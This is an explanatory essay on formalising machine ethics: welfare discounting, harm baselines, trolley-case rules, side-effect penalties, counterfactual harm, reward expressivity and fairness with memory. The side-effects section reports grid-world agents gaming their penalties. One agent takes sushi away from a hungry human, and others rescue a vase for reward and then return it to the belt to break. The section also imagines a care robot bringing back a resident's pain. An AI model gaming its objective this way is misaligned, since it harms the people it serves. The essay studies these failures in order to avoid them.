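The ethical objection to discounting is that a pain doesn't hurt less because it comes later. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey made this objection in 1928, and thought that people discount later enjoyments only because their imagination is weak. The objection is especially serious when the later welfare belongs to other people. At a discount factor of 0.99 a year, one person's suffering today outweighs the same suffering for each of 150 people 500 years from now, only because they were born later. Discounting money is less controversial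 because a sum invested today can grow, but that growth is no reason to value later welfare less.

One defence of discounting treats the discount factor as a probability. If there is a 10% chance after every week that the benefits of a plan end for good, a benefit in week t arrives with probability 0.9ᵗ⁻¹. The expected undiscounted sum is then the same as a discounted sum with γ = 0.9. This is a respectable reason to discount, because γ is now a forecast that can turn out right or wrong. However, the forecast has to be about the people affected. A robot with a 10% chance of breaking down each week shouldn't discount Ada's welfare by 10% for that reason, since her hip may still hurt after the robot is gone.

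Designers often avoid the issue by stopping the calculation at a fixed horizon. This is a harsher kind of discounting that gives full weight to every step up to the horizon and none to later steps. The painkiller ranks higher with a horizon of three or four weeks, and the physiotherapy ranks higher with any horizon of five weeks or more. The designer can extend the horizon to see whether the ranking settles. If it does, as in this case, the result agrees with the overtaking criterion and gives Ada's later weeks no less weight than her earlier ones. But this check depends on knowing what happens after week 3, and the assumption that each last state persists was a convenient guess.

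## What should an outcome be compared with to count as harm?

An agent can rank plans by welfare without a baseline. But many ethical codes make avoiding harm the most important duty, and whether an act harms someone usually depends on what we compare their situation with.

Suppose Ben has an infection and a welfare of 6, which will fall to 2 without treatment. The robot gives him an antibiotic and a sedative he doesn't need, and he ends up at 4. Without the sedative he would have ended up at 5, and a better antibiotic would have brought him to 8.

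| Baseline | Ben's welfare | Effect of the robot's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 6 | Harm of 2 |
| The robot does nothing | 2 | Benefit of 2 |
| The plan with some steps removed (here the sedative) | 5 | Harm of 1 |
| Best available alternative | 8 | Harm of 4 |

Each baseline has a weakness. Comparing the outcome with the starting state counts the infection as harm by the robot. Comparing it with doing nothing hides the harm from the needless sedative, because doing nothing is so bad for Ben. Removing steps from the plan reveals that harm but misses the poor choice of antibiotic. Comparing the outcome with the best alternative counts every imperfect treatment as a harm, even if Ben is far better off than he would be without a robot.

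The philosopher Elizabeth Harman avoids baselines by counting certain states, such as pain, disability and death, as harms in themselves. But *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) points out that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot arguably harms the winner, even though the winner is not left in a bad state.

### Two trolley cases

Lindner and colleagues apply several rules to two versions of the trolley problem. In the lever version, a bystander can divert the trolley from five people to one man. In the footbridge version, she can save the five only by pushing a big man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Saving the five gives the better final state in both versions, so the utilitarian rule requires her to pull the lever in the first and push the man in the second.

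The *do-no-harm* rule uses the baseline of removed steps. A plan may end with a bad fact only if that fact would still be true at the end no matter which of the plan's steps the agent left out. The man who dies would have lived if the bystander hadn't pulled the lever or pushed him, so the rule forbids both actions. The rule always permits doing nothing, because an empty plan has no steps to leave out.

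The rule must cover combinations of steps as well as single steps. If a robot gives Ben two doses of a sedative, each strong enough to make him fall, leaving out either dose alone would still let him fall, but leaving out both would prevent it. The rule also counts harm that the starting-state baseline misses. If the robot heals a burn on Ben's hand and then burns him again, he is no worse off than at the start, but he would have been better off without the last step.

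The *Asimovian* rule, named after the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, compares an outcome with the best alternative. It forbids a plan that ends with a bad fact if any other plan would have avoided that fact. In both versions, doing nothing would avoid the man's death and acting would avoid the other five deaths, so the rule permits no plan. Because it checks each bad fact separately, it in effect compares every plan with an outcome in which all six people survive, which no plan can produce.

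The *do-no-instrumental-harm* rule allows harm as a side effect but not as a means. To test whether a bad fact is a means, Lindner and colleagues delete it from the actions' effects and check whether the agent still achieves its goal. If diverting the trolley didn't kill the man, the five would still survive, so his death is a side effect. If pushing the man didn't leave him dead on the track, the trolley would hit the five, so his death is a means.

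| Rule | Pull the lever | Leave the lever | Push the man | Leave the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

The last rule matches many people's intuitions, but whether it permits pushing the man depends on how the modeller describes the scene. Lindner and colleagues use a single fact, that the man is dead on the track. A modeller could instead use two, that he is on the track and that he is dead. If his body stops the trolley whether or not he dies, deleting only his death leaves the five alive, so the rule permits pushing him.

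### Two harms in a burning building

Limarga and colleagues define three harm rules and apply them to their robot in the burning office building, where the employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them first.

- *No New Harm* forbids plans that end with a harm that was absent at the start.
- *Remove Harm* forbids plans that end with a harm that was present at the start.
- *Harm Avoidance* forbids both kinds of plan.

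All three rules excuse a harm that every available plan would end with. In the example, the damage from the fire counts as present at the start, and a plan removes it only by beginning with the extinguishing. The rules then permit these plans:

| What counts as harm | No New Harm | Remove Harm | Harm Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury only | Evacuate first | Any plan | Evacuate first |
| Damage only | Any plan | Extinguish first | Extinguish first |
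| Both equally | Evacuate first | Extinguish first | None |

When both count equally, Harm Avoidance permits nothing because the robot can't do two things first.

Limarga and colleagues intend No New Harm to capture the idea that an agent shouldn't actively cause harm. But the rule compares outcomes with the starting state, so it can't distinguish causing harm from allowing it. It holds the robot responsible for injuries that the fire would cause even without the robot. In the lever version of the trolley problem, where everyone is alive at the start, it would forbid leaving the lever alone as well as pulling it.

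Because Harm Avoidance excuses unavoidable harms, giving the robot a new ability can leave it with no permitted plan. Suppose the robot can't extinguish fires. The damage is then unavoidable, and the rule permits any plan that begins with the evacuation. If an engineer gives the robot a fire extinguisher, the damage becomes avoidable and the rule permits no plan, although the robot can still do everything it could do before.

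### When the rules permit nothing

Unlike the utilitarian rule, a harm rule can leave the robot without any permissible plan. Limarga and colleagues don't consider this a defect, since an ethical dilemma may be a situation in which every option violates a principle. Nashed and colleagues likewise welcomed such failures of the Golden Rule as a warning to designers. The warning is useful before the robot is in service, but it doesn't help during a fire, because standing still is also a plan that Harm Avoidance forbids. The robot could ask a human what to do, but that helps only if there is time for an answer.

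The robot therefore needs a fallback, and one option is to weigh the harms against each other. When Limarga and colleagues combined a penalty for injuries with a reward for extinguishing the fire, the utilitarian rule permitted the robot to evacuate the employees and then extinguish the fire, but it also permitted the opposite order, which leaves the employees injured. Ranking safety above damage worked better because it left only plans in which the robot evacuates the employees first and extinguishes the fire next.

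Ranking works less well if the robot keeps using Harm Avoidance. Applied to injuries alone, the rule leaves only the plans that begin with the evacuation. All of these end with damage, so the damage counts as unavoidable, and the rule allows the robot to evacuate everyone and then let the building burn down. This happens because damage in the model is either present or absent. A good fallback has to measure how much harm each plan does, so that the robot can choose the least harmful one. But the harm rules were attractive mainly because a designer wouldn't have to put a number on every state.

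### Penalties for side effects

A designer can't list every kind of damage in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that avoid unnecessary damage without such a list. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where r is the reward for its task, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines on simple learning agents in small grid worlds. A score of 1 meant the intended behaviour, and 0 meant the bad behaviour that the world was designed to reveal.

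Earlier methods used the starting state as the baseline, which gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but when it was penalized for deviating from this baseline, it took the sushi off the belt and scored 0 under either of two deviation measures. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

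Comparing the state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, since the human would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another problem, called *offsetting*. In a second world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A care robot with this baseline would similarly have a reason to bring Ada's pain back after relieving it.

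The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt. Some effects are delayed. For example, a vase placed on the belt breaks only when it reaches the end. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both the actual state and the baseline forward, assuming that the agent does nothing further. With this baseline, the agent avoided both interference and offsetting under every deviation measure they tested.

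The penalty also depends on how deviation from the baseline is measured. The simplest measure is based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, so breaking one vase carries the same penalty as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of reachability over all states. If all ten states in a world are reachable from the baseline, an action that leaves eight reachable has a penalty of 0.2, and one that leaves four has a penalty of 0.6. In a world where the agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner, agents using the simplest measure scored 0 with every baseline, while those using relative reachability scored close to 1.

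These penalties measure change rather than harm. They penalize an agent equally for losing the states in which a vase is intact and for losing the same number of states in which Ada can walk. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights learned from human feedback, which would bring in the human values that the penalties leave out.

The stepwise baseline also fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. If an agent driving on a winding road stopped steering, the car would crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues think such a baseline is hard to define without referring to a particular task.

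### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues make the baseline a *default action*, such as giving a placebo or following clinical guidelines, and measure harm in terms of a person's utility. If an agent takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here ā is the default action, and y\* is an outcome it might have produced. The formula weights each shortfall in utility by the probability of y\* given what actually happened. Taking the maximum with 0 leaves out cases where the default would have been no better.

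Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The default is no treatment.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient survives | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Survives only because of the treatment (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dies only because of the treatment (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |

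Both treatments raise the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.8, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for each. An agent that maximises survival is therefore indifferent between them, but Richens and colleagues say doctors favour treatment 1. To reflect this preference, they subtract λh from the utility, where h is the expected harm and λ is the extra weight given to it. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. In their model of the drug aripiprazole, lowering the dose slightly from the most effective level cut the expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

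A utility function over whole histories can't in general replace a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, because a history contains only what did happen. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, there is some change in the outcome probabilities under which maximising the objective leads to needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would have had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Retraining the agent on the new probabilities doesn't prevent this harm.

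However, harm is hard to calculate because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A trial would show only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. Given these figures, the harm could be anywhere from 0 (if everyone who dies under treatment would have died anyway) to 0.2 (if all of them would have survived without it). To tell the treatments apart, the agent needs a causal model of how they work.

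*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a counterfactual comparison to systems that help experts make predictions. Such a system can cause harm only when the expert would have been right without it. Under certain assumptions, observational data are enough to estimate or bound the system's average harm, which lets a user set a limit on that harm.

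The formula also covers only one person. If U were the sum of Ada's and Ben's utilities, an action that lowered Ben's utility by 5 and raised Ada's by 6 would count as causing no harm, so the robot has to calculate each person's harm separately. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that adding up the expected harms isn't always appropriate.

### Choosing the default

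Suppose Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but Alice has not harmed him, only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues get this result by comparing her choice with a default action, which here is giving Bob nothing. If Alice were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

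Beckers and colleagues instead use a *default utility*, a level of welfare below which an outcome can count as harm. In one of their examples, a customer doesn't tip a waiter. This harms the waiter in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in a European country where tips aren't customary, even though he loses the same amount of money in both places.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how blameworthy an act is by comparing it with every alternative and taking the largest result. For praise, they compare the act only with a default, such as doing nothing. Otherwise, Bob would deserve full praise for Tom's survival whenever he could have shot Tom and didn't.

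Beckers and colleagues object that comparing an outcome with that of a default action can hide harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action matches the default, so by the formula there is no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the right default here is no treatment, and that following the guidelines is the right default for a different question, such as whether a doctor harmed a patient by withholding the prescribed drug. This gives the right answers, but whoever asks the question has to know which default to choose.

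### Harm that would have happened anyway

Simple counterfactual comparison fails in cases of *pre-emption*, where one cause acts before another can. For example, if Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice's theft, so the comparison implies that Alice did not harm him.

Richens and colleagues solve this by counting only some of the paths through which an action has effects. Alice's theft deprived Bob of his clubs directly, and it also stopped Eve from stealing them. If the calculation holds Eve's actual behaviour fixed, it compares the theft with a world in which neither woman steals the clubs, so Alice has harmed Bob.

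Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Under their own definition, an act harms someone if the outcome is below the default utility and choosing that act rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, the modeller may hold any set of facts at their actual values. That includes Eve's behaviour, so Alice harmed Bob under this definition too.

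The main example in Beckers and colleagues' work is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its lane. It steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, whose utility is 0.5. His utility would have been 0 in a collision and 1, the default, if he had escaped unhurt. If we hold fixed that the cars didn't collide, he would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't call this *strict* harm, because the real alternative, a collision, was worse. The driver may reply that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both the stationary car and the fence. If he is right, the harm was strict. The dispute is then about which actions the car had available, which the manufacturer decided when it programmed the car.

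A definition of harm that allows any set of facts to be held fixed can also count too many acts as harmful. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who sees one of his soldiers drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier according to Beckers and colleagues' definition, even though the soldier would have died either way.

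Another pair of cases suggests that the causal facts alone can't determine which comparison to use. In one, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents Eve from stealing both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice can't stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death. Richens and colleagues describe both cases with the same equations, because in each case Alice's act produces the middle outcome and prevents the worst one. Yet intuitively, Alice harms Bob only when she robs him.

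Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed in the robbery and let it vary in the shooting. Beckers and colleagues' definition could give the same verdicts with a lower default utility for the shooting. Under either definition, someone has to decide what to compare Bob's fate with before calculating the harm. A robot in a situation its designers didn't foresee would have to make that decision itself, and neither definition includes a method for making it.

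## Can a utility function express duties, promises and fairness?

Suppose that at 9:00 the robot promised Ada to be with her at 10:00. At 10:00, Ben wants a visit just as much as she does. In a second history the robot promised nothing, but at 10:00 everyone is in the same place and feels the same as in the first. Many people would say that the robot ought to go to Ada in the first history and may go to either resident in the second. But if the model's state includes only where everyone is and how they feel, both histories have reached the same state at 10:00, and a function of that state must give the same number for both.

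A designer can fix this by adding a marker, like those for past harm, that records whether the robot has promised Ada a visit at 10:00. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) defines the general method, *memory augmentation*. The designer chooses a finite set of memory values, a starting value, and a rule that computes the next memory value from the current one, the action and the resulting state. The memory value becomes part of the state, and the rest of the world works as before.

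Adding n yes-or-no markers multiplies the number of states by up to 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten markers and about a million for twenty. The growth is smaller if some combinations are impossible. For example, the marker "the robot broke its promise to Ada" can be on only if the marker "the robot made a promise to Ada" is also on, so these two markers have three possible combinations instead of four.

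The designer must also decide what the markers are worth. If the robot loses 5 points for a broken promise and gains nothing for a kept one, it has a reason never to promise anything. If it gains 5 points for each kept promise, it has a reason to promise Ada dozens of things it would do anyway. A better model would penalise broken promises and count the good that promises do, such as letting Ada plan her morning.

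### Tasks that fit no reward

Without such markers, some tasks can't be turned into a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways a designer might say what she wants: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each, they prove that some cases can't be captured by any Markov reward.

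In their simplest example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, so the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. The state gives the agent's position but not the direction of its last move, and no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all others. Abel and colleagues explain that a reward is unlikely to rank two policies very differently if they behave almost identically. For example, a policy that goes right in every cell but one is nearly the same as always going right, but it fails the task.

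A smaller example of theirs has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. For the care robot, the states could be a morning round and an evening round, and on each round it visits either Ada or Ben first. The designer wants each resident to come first once a day. Let m and e be the rewards for the morning and evening, with a subscript for whoever comes first:

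| Policy | Reward per day | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada in the morning, Ben in the evening | m_A + e_B | Yes |
| Ben in the morning, Ada in the evening | m_B + e_A | Yes |
| Ada both times | m_A + e_A | No |
| Ben both times | m_B + e_B | No |

The total rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If m_A and e_B are 3 and the other two rewards are 1, the policies score 6, 2, 4 and 4, and one of the acceptable policies comes last. Discounting doesn't help, because it reduces the evening rewards by the same factor in every row. For the same reason, no Markov reward can rank one-day histories this way.

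The designer can solve the problem by adding a record of which resident the agent visited first in the morning to the state, then giving 1 point for visiting the other resident first in the evening. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) accordingly describes the limits found by Abel and colleagues as limits on rewards that are Markov with respect to the *same* state space.

Markers don't help with another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so they must have the same value. Suppose one robot would abandon Ada in a fire and another would save her, but no fire can ever happen in the model. No reward can give the second robot's policy a higher value. Someone who judges character as well as conduct would want to distinguish the two robots.

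Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. A designer can use Abel and colleagues' algorithm to check whether a suitable reward exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A policy's value is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these visit frequencies, so the requirement that acceptable policies score higher becomes a set of linear inequalities. A computer can efficiently solve these or show that they have no solution. The result applies only to the environments the designer considered. For example, a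 task may have a suitable reward in each of two care homes but no single reward that works in both.

Later work looks beyond a single Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that rewards consisting of several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the two rounds, one number could count the times Ada comes first and another the times Ben does, and a policy would be acceptable if both numbers were high enough. Another approach uses *reward machines*, small automata that track what has happened and set the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a ranking of policies that reward machines and linear temporal logic can produce but Markov rewards can't, and another that Markov rewards can produce but linear temporal logic can't.

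### Rewriting duties as values

To *consequentialize* a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which "do whatever has the best outcome" gives the same verdicts as the theory. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes a recipe from the philosopher James Dreier, which is to take whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, which is what the designer did by adding a marker to the state.

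The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing* gives the usual argument for doing this. Utilitarianism includes the appealing idea that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. But it has implications that few people accept, such as permitting torture whenever it produces slightly more pleasure overall. Other theories avoid these implications by giving up the appealing idea. A consequentializer keeps the idea and changes only the ranking of outcomes, hoping to preserve its appeal while avoiding the implications.

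Counting broken promises as bad isn't enough to reproduce ordinary morality. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. On that count, two broken promises are worse than one, so Abe should break his, but most people think he should keep it. Consequentializers therefore often make the ranking of outcomes relative to the agent. Abe may rank breaking his own promise as worse than two broken promises by others, because he has a special responsibility for his own. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives a more extreme version, which represents an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

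A robot's designer can easily do the same by penalising only the robot's own broken promises. With several robots, this penalty can defeat its purpose. Suppose each of two robots can break one promise to save the other from having to break two. Whatever the other does, each robot breaks fewer promises itself if it refuses to help, so both refuse and each breaks two. If both had helped, each would have broken only one.

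Brown argues that some theories can't be consequentialized at all. He represents a moral theory by the outcomes it permits to each agent in each choice. He calls the theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes such that the permitted ones are always those at the top. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: any two agents choosing from the same outcomes may choose the same ones.
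- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one permitted outcome.
- *Dominance*: if x is permitted and y is forbidden in one choice, y is forbidden in every choice that includes x.

Abe's duty to keep his own promise violates agent neutrality. A theory with several absolute prohibitions violates the second condition if an agent can't always obey all of them. Brown's example for the third is *satisficing* utilitarianism, which permits any outcome with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available:

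| Available well-being | Minimum required | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

In the first choice, 100 is permitted and 80 is forbidden. By dominance, 80 should be forbidden in the second choice too, but the theory permits it. No fixed ranking can produce both verdicts.

An obvious reply is that the value of an outcome may depend on who is choosing and on what else is available. Brown answers that many different rankings would then fit the same theory equally well, because only comparisons for the same agent, or within the same set of alternatives, would matter. There would no longer be a single "good" that everyone ought to maximise. He thinks these limits help consequentialism, because a view that every moral theory could satisfy would be empty.

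The encyclopedia uses "consequentialist" more broadly. It includes a theory by the philosopher Ted Sider that has two rankings, one by everyone's good and one by the good of everyone except the agent. An act is permitted unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Someone with a severe headache may therefore take their last aspirin or give it to a stranger whose headache is mild. Brown's definition excludes this theory, which also violates dominance.

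Brown's requirement of a unique ranking matters less to a designer than to a philosopher, because a robot needs only one function that makes it behave correctly, even if many others would work as well. The designer can also record in the state which options the robot had. Moral dilemmas are a harder problem, because a utility function can't classify every available plan as wrong, as Harm Avoidance did in the burning office building. Hibbard argues that utility functions can express the preferences behind a set of rules and resolve conflicts between the rules. This holds if the rules yield a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. Such a function always resolves the conflict, as he says, but people who believe in moral dilemmas think that some conflicts have no right resolution.

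### A separate moral constraint

In 2021 Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein proposed keeping duties out of the utility function altogether. As Nashed and colleagues describe the proposal, the system has a value function V for its task and a *moral principle* ρ, which is either true or false of each policy π. The system solves

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

It therefore chooses the policy that is best for the task among those that satisfy the principle. This handles the morning and evening rounds without a marker, because ρ can be true of the two fair policies and false of the others. The robot then picks the more efficient of the two.

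Following the principle usually lowers the task value the system can achieve. The *price of morality* is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy without the principle and the value of the best policy with it. Suppose that keeping promises lowers the robot's task value from 20 to 14 in a state where it has promised Ada a visit, and from 12 to 10 in a state where it has promised Ben one. The price of morality is the larger loss, 6. Nashed and colleagues prefer the largest difference to an average because an average could hide a state in which the principle greatly reduces task value. A designer can use this measure to see how much task value the robot gives up, but not whether the promises were worth it.

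If no policy satisfies the principle, as happened with the Golden Rule in risky lane merges, the system is *unrealizable*, and the designer has to weaken the principle or change the robot's task.

Nashed and colleagues object to adding task reward and ethical reward together because, they argue, a large enough task gain can always outweigh the ethical part, so the sum can't guarantee ethical behaviour. With a known, finite model, however, a designer can set the penalty for violations high enough to prevent this. For example, if no policy gains more than 50 points by risking a violation, and every such policy has at least a 0.1% chance of one, any penalty above 50,000 makes the robot choose a policy without risk, provided one exists. But the designer would have to recalculate this figure whenever someone changed the task rewards or lengthened the shift. A constraint needs no such adjustment,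 although its guarantee also depends on the model's probabilities being right.

### When a violation is only probable

The robot usually can't be certain whether an action will violate a duty. Suppose it has promised Ada to be back by 10:20, and Ben asks for something that may take too long. One design subtracts 1,000 points for a broken promise. Another forbids any errand with more than a 0.5% chance of breaking the promise.

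| Errand for Ben | Gain | Chance of breaking the promise | Gain minus expected penalty | With the penalty | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching his glasses | 2 | 0.1% | +1 | Goes | Goes |
| Looking for his book | 2 | 1% | −8 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Helping him after a fall | 50 | 1% | +40 | Goes | Refuses |
| Straightening a picture | 0.5 | 0.4% | −3.5 | Refuses | Goes |

The penalty gives better results in the last two rows. A small risk of breaking a promise is worth taking to help Ben when he has fallen, but not to straighten a crooked picture. The limit ignores the size of the gain, whether the risk is above or below 0.5%. That can be an advantage for a duty such as not killing anyone, where many people would want a limit that holds no matter how much convenience is at stake. With a penalty, enough convenience always outweighs the risk. A designer can combine the two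 by setting a limit for serious risks and a penalty for risks below it.

Making the limit or the penalty absolute doesn't work. If the limit is zero, every policy may be forbidden, because even a robot that goes straight to Ada could break down on the way. If the penalty is infinite, every policy with any risk has an expected value of minus infinity, so the robot treats a risk of one in a billion the same as near certainty. Ranking promises above all other values avoids this problem, but then the robot would leave Ben on the floor to become slightly more likely to keep its promise to Ada.

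A limit on the risk of breaking a promise also has to apply to the right unit, whether that is a single errand or a whole policy. If the robot takes 200 separate errands, each with a 0.5% chance of a broken promise, the chance that it breaks at least one is about 63%. A principle that judges whole policies can limit this overall chance. The robot then has to decide how to divide the permitted risk among its errands, and it may use most of it on trivial ones early in the shift.

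### Fairness that depends on the past

Whether a distribution is fair can also depend on what happened earlier. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, a program delivers 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country 40,000, but under the first, people in country B wait two months for protection.

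Alamdari and colleagues describe a standard of fairness with three functions. One gives each person or group a status based on the history so far, such as the number of vaccines received. Another selects when to assess fairness, and the third combines the statuses at those times into a score. *Long-term fairness* applies only at the end, *periodic fairness* at regular intervals, and *anytime fairness* at every step. *Bounded fairness* applies whenever some condition holds, such as after every million vaccines.

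For the two vaccine plans, suppose the status at the end of each month is the total received so far, and the score is the sum of the smaller country's totals. The first plan scores 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000, and the second scores 10,000 + 20,000 + 30,000 + 40,000 = 100,000. Under long-term fairness, both score 40,000.

Reducing each moment to a single number can discard information about who was treated unfairly. Suppose a robot visits Ada three times and Ben once in the first week. In the second week, it could do the same again or visit Ada once and Ben three times. The worse-off resident gets one visit a week in both cases, so a score based on the weekly minimum can't distinguish between them. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding up each person's differences from the average over time before combining the results across people. If the robot swaps the visits, both residents end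 up at 0. If it repeats the first week, Ada ends up at +2 and Ben at −2. Whether a good week makes up for a bad one depends on what the resident missed, since extra visits later can make up for missed conversation but not for untreated pain.

The robot has to remember the relevant past to apply such a standard. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough to determine everyone's status from the present state exactly when the status function takes finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that produce it. A status that depends on who had the first visit this morning meets these conditions, but the total number of visits Ben has ever had doesn't, because it can grow forever. In practice most tasks end, and counting one resident's visits over a shift of 100 visits takes only 101 memory values.

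*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older events less weight, which keeps the memory within fixed bounds however long the system runs. If a visit loses 10% of its remaining weight each round, a resident's total can never exceed 10, but a visit from 50 rounds ago counts for about half a percent as much as a new one. This may be reasonable for turns at the front of a queue, but a resident whom the robot neglected all last winter would have almost no claim left by summer. Discounting would be wrong for promises, because a promise keeps its full force until the robot fulfils it or is released from it.

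Alamdari and colleagues also trained learning agents with different kinds of memory. In one simulation, a shop baked one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and the server chose which of five customers should get it. The doughnut went to waste if that customer wasn't at the counter. The reward for a step was 0 if the doughnut was wasted. Otherwise, it was the logarithm of a Nash product, calculated by adding one to the number of doughnuts each customer had received so far and multiplying the results. The most successful learning agent used each real step to work out what would have happened if the customers had previously received different numbers of doughnuts. This let it learn about many possible pasts from one experience, and it was possible because the memory rule and the reward were known. An agent that had to learn what to remember did better than some agents with hand-designed memories.

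The same method also did best in a simulation of a bank lending to two groups, where all the agents reached the required 10% profit margin. The fairness score was the difference in the number of loans the two groups received. If one group were twice as large as the other, a perfect score would therefore mean that its members each got half as many loans on average.

### Checks on single steps

Stewart (2026), in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, a workshop paper, argues that checking each action of an AI system separately can miss harm done by the whole sequence. In the paper's main example, a company selects job applicants in three stages. The standard requires that the pass rate for a protected group be at least 80% of the rate for the majority. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the stages go as follows:

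| Stage | Majority pass rate | Protected group pass rate | Ratio | Majority remaining | Protected group remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 900 | 720 |
| Skills assessment | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 720 | 461 |
| Interview | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 461 | 235 |

Every stage meets the standard, but the overall ratio is 235 to 461, or about 0.51. The ratios multiply because each stage selects from those who passed the one before. Three stages with the same minimum ratio would each need at least 0.93 to guarantee 0.80 overall.

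Stewart calls this *ethical non-closure*, meaning that every action satisfies the rules for actions but the sequence violates the rules for sequences. The paper is conceptual and presents no theorems or empirical tests. The hiring calculation is correct, but it doesn't depend on AI, since three human departments could produce the same figures. Checking each stage separately can also be too strict. Ratios of 0.70, 1 and 1.20 multiply to 0.84, which passes overall even though the first stage fails.

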